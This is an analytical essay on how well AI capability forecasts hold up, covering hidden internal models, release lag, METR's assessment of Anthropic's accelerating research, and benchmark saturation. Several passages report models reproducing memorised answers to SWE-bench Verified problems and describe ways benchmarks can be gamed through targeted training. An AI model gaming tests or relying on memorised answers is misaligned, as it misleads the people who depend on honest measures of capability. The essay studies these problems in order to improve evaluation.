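OpenAI's target of an intern-level AI researcher by September 2026 is harder to check. A company may set a target that it has only an even chance of meeting, so a target is not a forecast. There is also no standard test for "intern-level". Someone could argue that OpenAI had met its target by citing a proof of a famous conjecture, which goes far beyond an intern's work. Someone else could argue that it had not by citing the company data that Naam collected, in which models struggle with much shorter pieces of everyday research.

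Statements about dangerous capabilities are rarer. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that AI capable of causing an incident with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths seemed likely to arrive that year. *2025 in AI predictions* judges this "likely false". But in April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, so Brundage may have been only a few months early. Nobody can be sure, because he predicted what AI could do, and no incident of that size has shown that it can.

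### Sceptics by the same standard

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, also makes predictions that others can check. He and Brundage had bet on a list of difficult tasks, and Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct, since AI could perhaps do one. Marcus deserves credit for a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong, although it is usually safe to predict that something dramatic will not happen within months.

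Marcus did much worse on mathematics. In July 2025, Schmidt predicted that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". An AI achieved a perfect Olympiad score the following July and solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. A strict judge might count only the September result and say that Schmidt's forecast came true two months late, but Marcus was still much further off. If the Olympiad result is enough, and "pure fantasy" means a 1% chance and "likely" means 70%, Marcus's Brier score is 0.98 and Schmidt's is 0.09, where lower is better.

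Both of Marcus's predictions came from the same general doubt about AI. It led him to predict well on a varied list of tasks, some of which need common sense or sustained attention, but poorly on problems where a computer can check the answer. FutureSearch, the most cautious contributor to *AI 2027*'s forecasts, had also expected obstacles to slow AI down, namely research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. In April 2026 it still considered these obstacles real but was less sure that they would slow development by much.

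### Which predictions people remember

Lists of famous predictions make forecasters look too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by 4 September, only one had come true, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other four, including the statements by Amodei and Musk, were too fast. *2025 in AI predictions* warns of the same selection effect, because people who expect little to happen seldom make notable predictions about the next year.

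The effect can be large even if forecasters as a group have no bias. Suppose a capability will arrive in 24 months, and forecasts are normally distributed around that date with a standard deviation of eight months. The earliest 5% of forecasts will average about 7.5 months. Someone who recorded only those would conclude that forecasters are more than 16 months too fast, while recording only the latest 5% would make them look too slow by the same amount.

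Vague claims are either left off both kinds of list or included with a debatable verdict. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the Ledger counts this as a miss. Yet by September 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue from its programming agent was more than $500 million. Whether the prediction came true depends on how many workers must use agents, and how independently the agents must act, before they count as having "joined the workforce".

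Company leaders may be more accurate than outsiders because they see unreleased models and know their companies' plans. But they also need to attract investors, staff and customers, which gives them a reason to promise rapid progress and may make them less accurate. If the commercial motive dominated, their wrong forecasts should nearly always be too fast. The best-known wrong forecasts are too fast, but OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was too slow, and there are too few statements to separate the two influences.

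More precise predictions would be easier to check. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt proposed a definition precise enough to test this prediction, and put the chance of it coming true at around 6%. He credited the company for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also predicted intermediate steps, which others could have checked before the deadline.

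## What forecasters cannot see: unreleased models

AI companies use their newest models for weeks or months before anyone outside can test them. Forecasters therefore work from the public frontier, the best capability shown by models outsiders can see. The internal frontier, the best capability that exists inside the companies, is further ahead. A steady lead has little effect on the accuracy of forecasts of public test scores, but those forecasts go wrong when the lead changes. Estimates of what AI can already do are too low whether or not the lead changes.

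### The arithmetic of a hidden lead

Suppose outsiders see each advance L months after it happens inside a company, and capability doubles every D months. The internal frontier is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L ÷ D).

If time horizons double every four months and public models lag internal ones by four months, the best internal model has twice the time horizon of the best public one. For example, when the best public model has a horizon of 20 hours, a model with a horizon of 40 hours already exists. But the public trend has the same slope as the internal one, so a forecaster who extends it will predict next year's public scores correctly without knowing about the lag.

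A change in the lag does affect public scores. Over a year, outsiders see

12 + lag at the start − lag at the end

months of internal progress. If the lag shrinks from six months to two, they see 16 months of progress in 12, and a forecaster who had the underlying pace exactly right ends up with a pace ratio of 1.33. If the lag grows from two months to six, they see only eight months of progress, and the ratio is 0.67. Progress seems to have stalled, although nothing has slowed down inside the companies.

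Faster progress also makes the same lag worth more:

| Lag | Internal lead if capability doubles every 4 months | Internal lead if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |

Forecasters also learn late that the pace of progress has changed. If progress speeds up inside a company today, public scores will follow the old trend for another L months, so checking them in the meantime will not reveal the change.

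Most forecasting questions resolve on published scores, so their outcomes depend on how soon a company or tester publishes a result. Publication can come long before the public can use the model.

### How o3 split a survey in two

AI Digest's survey about 2025 had been open for about three weeks when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Binksmith and colleagues noted that o3's FrontierMath score of 24% was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

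Rough medians for the two groups follow from the final score of 40.7% and the errors that Epoch AI found, about 30 points too low before the announcement and 10 too high after it:

| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Best known score | 2% | 24% |
| Median forecast for the end of 2025 | About 10% | About 50% |
| Direction | Too slow | Too fast |
| Pace ratio, in log-odds | 2.1 | 0.7 |

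The overall median was almost exactly right only because the survey mixed two groups who were wrong in opposite directions. If OpenAI had kept o3 secret until its release in April 2025, everyone would have answered like the first group, and the survey would have looked like strong evidence that forecasts are too slow. If OpenAI had announced o3 three weeks earlier than it did, the survey would have looked like evidence that forecasts are too fast.

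The early respondents' pace ratio of 2.1 exaggerates how badly they misjudged the pace of progress. Measured in log-odds, 78% of the rise from 2% to 40.7% came with the announcement of o3. That model must have been finished or nearly finished while they were answering, so they were mainly wrong about what already existed. The later respondents knew about o3 and perhaps took its sudden disclosure as a sign that scores would keep rising almost as fast.

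They also had reasons to be careful with the 24%. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to the problems and solutions, except 50 that Epoch AI held back. The survey's organisers called the score unconfirmed because they did not know how much o3 had cost to run. Their figure was a best guess based on estimates of that cost and what humans would cost.

Respondents had even less warning about hacking. On OpenAI's own set of professional hacking tasks, o1 scored 23%, o3 58% and Deep Research 70%, but the o3 and Deep Research results came out after the survey had closed. Not having seen those results may explain some of the respondents' error on Cybench.

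### LEAP's time-horizon question

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest published horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR had tested that version in March, before the first panelist answered. The experts forecast 1.18 doublings over more than eight months, but 1.05 of those had happened before they answered.

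The hidden model was only part of the problem. The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, which is METR's old trend from 2019 to 2025 and not the faster recent one. The effects of the out-of-date starting point and the slow trend can be separated by correcting one at a time:

| Starting horizon on 20 April | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
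| 1.5 hours (published) | About 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours (already measured) | About 7 months | 7.0 hours |
| 1.5 hours (published) | 4 months | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours (already measured) | 4 months | 13 hours |

Either correction alone roughly doubles the forecast. The panelists could not have known METR's result, but they could have known about the faster trend. They could also have guessed that a model better than 1.5 hours existed, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and described it as a leap in ability. The published medians pool answers from before and after 8 May, so the uninformed forecasts may have been even lower than the medians suggest.

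The year isn't over, but METR found in November that the best models can finish tasks about a work week long, so all three medians were almost certainly too slow. The panel's longer forecasts will probably prove too slow as well. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2028. A 3.1-hour horizon would reach eight hours after 1.4 doublings, or five and a half months at a four-month doubling time.

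### How long is the lag?

Outsiders can only estimate how far public models lag behind unreleased ones, and informal guesses range from about two months to about six. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* measures in months how far staff's knowledge is ahead of the public's, and uses two months as its example. It also notes that the lag may grow or shrink.

Public dates show only the minimum time that a model existed before its general release. Four months passed between the announcement of o3 and its release. In April 2026 Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's hacking ability too dangerous for general use, so it gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. On 9 June, at least ten weeks after METR tested Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to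 a weaker model. Both models had existed for some time before these dates, and outsiders do not know how long.

Governments have also started to delay releases. According to an October 2026 analysis on the legal website Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A voluntary framework announced that month would give the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. Even a 30-day delay is a quarter of the doubling time if capability doubles every four months.

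Forecasters can still account for a restricted model if somebody publishes its test results. Most people couldn't use Mythos Preview in May, but anyone could read its time horizon. A restricted model with published scores distorts forecasts less than a secret model that its developer plans to release to everyone next month.

Companies also get more out of a model than the public does, even when both have the same one. *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) gives an illustration in which a single 36-hour research run at a leading company uses 31 million tokens, while a $200-a-month subscription would allow about 3 million in the same time. The AI forecaster Peter Wildeford makes an offhand estimate that the overall difference in computing power is something like 10,000 times, and it is hard to dispute that companies have more. A test with a small token budget, like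 AISI's earlier ones, can therefore understate what companies can do internally, even if the model is public.

Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the lag will probably grow. Releasing a model takes safeguards, legal work, agreements with cloud providers and extra training for ordinary customers. All this work slows down research at a company that uses AI to build better AI, and such a company doesn't need its model to be good at making slides. Releasing a powerful model might also provoke a public or government reaction that the company could avoid by keeping the model internal. A company that stops releasing its best models loses revenue to competitors that release theirs, but Patel thinks reaching superintelligence first would be worth much more to it than that revenue.

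There is already pressure to withhold models for safety reasons. Parekh summarises an Axios report from November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable models can be safely released. If the companies withhold these models, the release lag could last indefinitely, and public scores could flatten while capability keeps rising. A forecaster who predicted slow public progress would then be rated accurate despite badly underestimating the danger.

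### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside look at an internal frontier so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on training compute, headcount, AI usage and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. They didn't use the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

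Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier rate. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", leaving out the limit to well-specified tasks. This omission matters because METR considers the link between progress on those tasks and wider real-world ability uncertain.

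The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that most fit the data about equally well.

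The unreleased models matter most for deciding whether progress jumped once or has accelerated lastingly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models make that much harder to believe, and they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders could not tell from public data which had happened, although the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

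When METR included models from all developers, however, the acceleration was only a factor of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' are. The 1.4 figure may be more useful for forecasting the best score by any company.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, calculated how much research would have to speed up to double the pace of capability growth. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If the two had contributed equally, and computing power kept growing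 at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Better methods depend in turn on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement takes nine times as much work, because the pace rises only with the square root of the work.

Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. She raises her final estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at a similar figure, about 12 times, but this comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR had good reason for caution because in its own trial, described in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), experienced developers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools while believing that the tools made them faster.

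Outsiders may be unable to read the strongest evidence. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for forecasters, and it is one of the hardest to check.

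METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, could say where a redaction mattered, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic could refuse requests, and partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. The finding deserves more trust than a company's statement about itself, but less than a result others can reproduce.

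### Reasons to report too little or too much

Anthropic's published statements were less alarming than its private ones in at least one case. In its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. One of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

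The public sentence was consistent with the company's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two. Readers most needed to know whether the estimate was "not yet two" or "roughly two", because a factor of two is the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

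A company has several motives to report too little. Crossing a threshold can bring new obligations, a high number can attract regulators, and details can help competitors. A company also has motives to report too much. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called on the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports that argument.

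It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's filings for its share sale suggest that forecasts are too slow or too fast. In early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. Warning investors early can also protect a company from later lawsuits, so the statement may be as much a legal precaution as a measurement.

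*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI declared it had met its goal of having an intern-level AI researcher by that month. OpenAI defined this as a system that can do a well-specified research task of a few days with some human guidance. The definition is reasonable, but OpenAI set the target, chose what would count and judged the result, and it had an obvious reason to announce success.

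Together, these cases show no consistent direction. Companies seem to understate a number when it would trigger a duty and to report more generous numbers when they have promised a result. That is a guess from a handful of examples, but a forecaster who relies on company statements should at least ask what the company would have to do because of each number.

### Do insiders forecast better?

Someone who can see a company's unreleased models should have a large advantage in short-range forecasts. If public scores lag internal ones by four months, an employee forecasting public scores four months ahead already knows roughly what the models can do and only has to guess when the company will publish. For a forecast a year ahead, the employee still has to predict eight months of further progress, with the same uncertainty as everyone else.

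Thibault Sottiaux, who heads OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, wrote in September that having GPT-6 Astra before its general release had raised productivity so much that the team would ship some products about six months earlier than planned. Outsiders could not have foreseen this gain, and the team had not foreseen it either, or it would have planned differently.

Forecasts looking more than a few months ahead have a weaker record. OpenAI's forecast about AI discoveries was too slow, while Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was too fast. On the LEAP panel, employees of AI companies gave much the same answers as other experts. Even at Anthropic, staff who could see all the data did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

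Forecasters close to the companies were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz is unsympathetic because people inside the companies had been saying for months that what they saw implied very fast progress. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had also put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, so outsiders had some of the information but did not believe it.

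Their scepticism made sense, because employees who expect fast progress would say the same thing whether or not their models justified it. METR's assessment was more persuasive because it came from people without that interest. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how, within two weeks, the AI Futures Project and others moved their dates for advanced AI earlier. A single heavily redacted report prompted these changes, which suggests that forecasters had been missing important information.

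### What companies could disclose

The easiest useful disclosure would be the date a model became available to most of a company's employees, which reveals nothing about how the company built it. METR dated each model by when it became available to most Anthropic employees, which allowed it to put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. If companies published this date with each release, outsiders could calculate the lag between internal and public availability and see whether it was growing.

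Test scores for the best internal model would help more, because without them nobody outside the companies can score a forecast of the internal frontier. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) predicted how well the best internal model would do on Cybench and expected it to be ahead of the public models. The forecast is precise, with rules about cost and a limit of ten attempts per task, but only the companies can tell whether it was right.

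Companies could also publish the uncertainty in their estimates. A central estimate and a range would have told readers of Anthropic's August report much more. Its February report had a similar weakness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers could not see.

Anthropic objects that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. The risk of speeding up other developers is a serious reason to withhold details about algorithms and bottlenecks, even for people who care only about safety, because helping every company accelerate would make the problem worse.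 It is a much weaker reason to withhold dates and overall scores. Anthropic let METR publish the growth of an index that includes unreleased models, which suggests it does not consider such figures very dangerous.

A regulator could see the unpublished evidence without making it public. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. That would inform the government, but public forecasts would improve only if officials released some of what they learned.

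Patel would go much further and forbid companies to use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. This extends Amodei's proposal for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which did not include public release. Under Patel's rule, the models doing AI research could never be far ahead of the ones outsiders test, although their successors still could be. One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release, because users could get around the safeguards and get help with weapons or cyberattacks. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build the next one. This reply is strongest when the company cannot trust the model's own behaviour. It is weaker when the danger comes from malicious users, because the company's researchers are not trying to misuse the model.

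## How tests that reach their ceiling distort forecasts

Forecasters can also misjudge models that anyone can test. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, but it distorts forecasts well before then. Forecasters who expect scores to rise in a straight line will predict too slow a rise while scores are low and too fast a rise near the top. Once the test is saturated, a model that improved faster than forecast scores about the same as one that improved as forecast.

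### The S-shaped path of a score

Suppose models improve steadily, so that the log-odds of their score on a test rise by 1 every six months:

| Months | Score | Gain in the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 6 | 5% | 3 points |
| 12 | 13% | 8 points |
| 18 | 29% | 16 points |
| 24 | 53% | 24 points |
| 30 | 75% | 22 points |
| 36 | 89% | 14 points |
| 42 | 96% | 7 points |

When models improve at a constant rate in log-odds, their scores follow an S-curve. A small step in log-odds changes a score p by p(1 − p) times the step. That factor is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.02 at 2%, so the same improvement adds roughly 13 times as many points in the middle as near the bottom.

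The curve also explains the mistake Todd found in some of his slow forecasts. A rise from 2% to 4% equals a rise from 10% to 12% in percentage points, but in log-odds it is more than three times as large (0.71 against 0.20) and close to a rise from 10% to 20%.

Real tests follow the curve only roughly, because their questions vary in difficulty. If half the questions are easy and half are very hard, scores will stall around 50%. Progress on FrontierMath has been fairly steady in log-odds, however. The best score rose by about 3 points a month in 2025 and then by about 6 a month until September 2026, but the monthly gain in log-odds rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems in June may explain part of that increase.

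### Too slow at the bottom, too fast near the top

A forecaster might assume that scores will keep rising by as many points every six months as they did in the last six. At month 6 in the table, this forecaster would predict a score of 12% a year later, but the actual score is 29%. At month 24, the forecaster would predict 100% a year later, but the actual score is 89%. The first forecast is too slow by 17 points and the second is too fast by 11, although the pace of progress never changed.

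Some of the errors in earlier sections fit this pattern. Forecasts for MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro started from scores of about 7% and were far too slow, while the forecast for SWE-bench Verified started above 50% and was too fast. If straight-line thinking were the only cause, forecasters' apparent bias would depend mostly on how new the tests they were given were. Organisers prefer tests with plenty of room left, so forecasts would tend to look too slow.

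It can't be the only cause, though. The 2021 forecast for MMLU started from 44%, where a straight-line projection works quite well for a while, and the forecasters still expected only about half the progress that occurred.

### What a full test does to the record

Near a test's ceiling, percentage scores also make underestimates of progress look smaller than equally large overestimates. Suppose the best model scores 80% on a test and the forecast for next year is 95%. If models improve twice as much as forecast, measured in log-odds, the score will be 98.9%. If they don't improve at all, it will stay at 80%. Both outcomes are equally far from the forecast in log-odds, but the forecast misses by about 4 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second.

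Converting scores to log-odds corrects for the ceiling only if a perfect score is possible. If faulty questions keep every model from scoring above 96%, a forecast close to that limit will look almost exactly right even if progress is two or four times as fast as forecast. Progress slower than forecast will still show up as a lower score. Unbiased forecasts for tests near their ceiling can therefore look too fast on average.

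The problem is worse when a forecast is above the test's real ceiling, because the forecast then can't look too slow, however much AI improves. This may have happened with SWE-bench Verified.

### The flaws in SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a software problem and the code from before it was fixed. The model must change the code to pass automatic checks that it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

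They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the checks required a particular fix, such as one using a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they tested for features that the description hadn't asked for. The remaining flawed tasks had other faults.

In total, 82 problems, or 16.4% of the test, were flawed. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the real ceiling was about 84%, and any higher forecast was bound to be too fast. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 88% for the end of 2025, and *AI 2027* had forecast 85% for the middle of that year.

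The best score rose from o3's 71.7% to 80.9% during 2025, a gain of 0.5 in log-odds. As a share of the 418 other problems, it rose from 86% to 97%, a gain of 1.6. The respondents' forecast had implied a gain of about 1.1. Their clearest overestimate on a test may therefore have come from misjudging the ceiling rather than the pace of progress.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because the answers were in its training data. One problem required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some problems.

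If the best model at the end of 2025 also solved 31 of the flawed problems and o3 solved none, the gain on the sound problems shrinks from 1.6 to about 0.3. So the audit weakens SWE-bench Verified as evidence that forecasts were too fast, but it doesn't show that they were too slow.

OpenAI was criticising a version of the test that it had helped create. It no longer reports scores on that version and recommends a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer signs of leaked answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

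### METR's widening error bars

A time horizon has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it only go up to a certain length. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and some that it can't, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of where the model's ability ends.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width of interval |
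|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 doublings |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 doublings |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, and those for Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If horizons double every four months, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than 14 months of progress, so a forecast could be off by a year and still fall inside it.

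In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, so the tasks available when she made the forecast could not have measured the outcome properly. The 80% horizon is further from the ceiling because it is much shorter for the same model. A stricter threshold, such as 99%, would be of limited help because METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

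With so few hard tasks, the method of analysis also matters more. METR (2026) tested this in March by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved by Opus 4.6. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

Leaving out the tasks METR had made public lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Estimates for most other models changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the change mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

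The lower figure would also make the error in Cotra's forecast look smaller as of February, though the forecast would still be too slow. Opus 4.6 was more than five months ahead of her forecast path by the published estimate, but only about two months ahead by the lower one.

Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but some corrections raise them. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

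### A limit that keeps scores off the ceiling

AISI's set of hacking tasks reached its ceiling at about the same time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could both solve all six of the longest tasks, although GPT-5.5 solved the sixth reliably only after AISI removed its token limit. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons.

The limit thus makes models fail often enough for AISI to measure them. AISI's later estimate of about 14 hours, made with a higher limit, was longer than any task in the suite it had described that spring. Unless AISI had since added longer tasks, it got this figure partly by extending the fitted curve past its longest task.

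Both organisations have since moved to harder tests. AISI uses practice ranges, where it can record how many steps of an attack a model completes as well as whether it finishes. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten. But GPT-6.2 Astra has solved even the harder Zero Energy range in every attempt, so success rates on that range can't measure further improvement.

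Models still have room to improve on the open-ended tasks that METR added in November. For example, Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But when grades depend on opinion, it is harder to write a forecast that everyone will score the same way.

### Fourteen tasks and a famous chart

In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* criticised the evidence behind METR's chart. Most of that year's progress was between horizons of one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR had also published descriptions of the tasks, many of which involved hacking contests or machine learning. A company that trained its models on those subjects could raise their horizons, even without meaning to.

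The post also suggested that METR's choice of a logistic curve made an exponential trend almost inevitable. A METR employee replied that other curves produce the same trend, and posted an example. The trend arises because task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall scores rise at a roughly constant rate. Another reader had found a similar trend without assuming any particular curve. The post's author largely accepted this point.

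The complaint about sample size held up better. A co-author of METR's original paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people over-interpret the chart. Gaming also remains possible. Results on METR's private tasks can show whether a model has memorised the public ones, but not whether a company has trained it heavily on the same kinds of work. If companies train this way every year, METR's trend may continue while other abilities improve more slowly.

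In April 2026, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked why METR didn't pay for more long tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 98% of the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes, but those results are almost no evidence of whether it can do a day's work. METR staff agreed that they could not accurately measure Opus 4.6's ability. They explained that collecting their existing human completion times had taken several researcher-years, and that few tasks longer than 16 hours are self-contained. METR and Epoch AI had built one set of longer tasks, MirrorCode, but models partly saturated it during its development.

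The staff also defended the comparisons between models. The wide intervals come mostly from uncertainty about the tasks, which all models share. If the tasks are unusually easy, every model's estimated horizon is too long, but the ranking may still be right.

However, a different definition can change the growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measured the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested, rather than the longest it completes 50% of the time. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People fail more often on longer tasks, so the standard gets easier as tasks get longer. METR puts little weight on its human success rates because the people it tested had weak incentives to finish long tasks, which would make the models look better by comparison. Still, forecasters who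 say that AI will reach "human-level" horizons need to say which definition they mean.

Cotra doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful for much longer tasks. In Planned Obsolescence, she points out that a team can split most month-long software projects into smaller pieces, which it can't easily do with an hour of debugging. An AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up. Its measured horizon could rise sharply without a similar rise in underlying ability, and a forecast based on steady doublings would look far too slow. She expects this to work only partly, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

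### When a new test replaces a full one

Replacing a saturated test makes further improvement measurable, but a forecast made on the old test may not be comparable with a result on the new one. For example, METR's change of tasks in January 2026 cut its estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. Suppose a forecaster had correctly predicted that horizons would keep doubling every 165 days on the old tasks. If the forecast were judged on the new tasks, and horizons there kept doubling every 131 days, the pace ratio would be 1.26. The forecast would look about a quarter too slow, even though it was correct for the old tasks.

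Running the same models on both tests shows how the results differ. METR did this, so doubling times are available for both. A forecasting question can also name the version of the test that will decide it, but that version may reach its ceiling, or evaluators may stop using it and leave the question without a result. METR had not published horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 by early September, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the best models.

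### Indices that join many tests

An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by putting many tests on one scale. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a simple version, each model has an ability, each test has a difficulty and a slope, and

log-odds of the score = slope × (ability − difficulty).

Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test and model B scores 90%. On a harder test, B scores 10% and model C scores 50%. If both slopes are 1, B is 2.2 units above A, and C is 2.2 units above B. C is therefore 4.4 units above A, although A and C never took the same test. Researchers can keep adding harder tests and stop using those that have reached their ceiling, as long as some models have taken both the old and new tests. The drawback, as Fithian notes, is that the units have no everyday meaning, unlike hours of human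 work.

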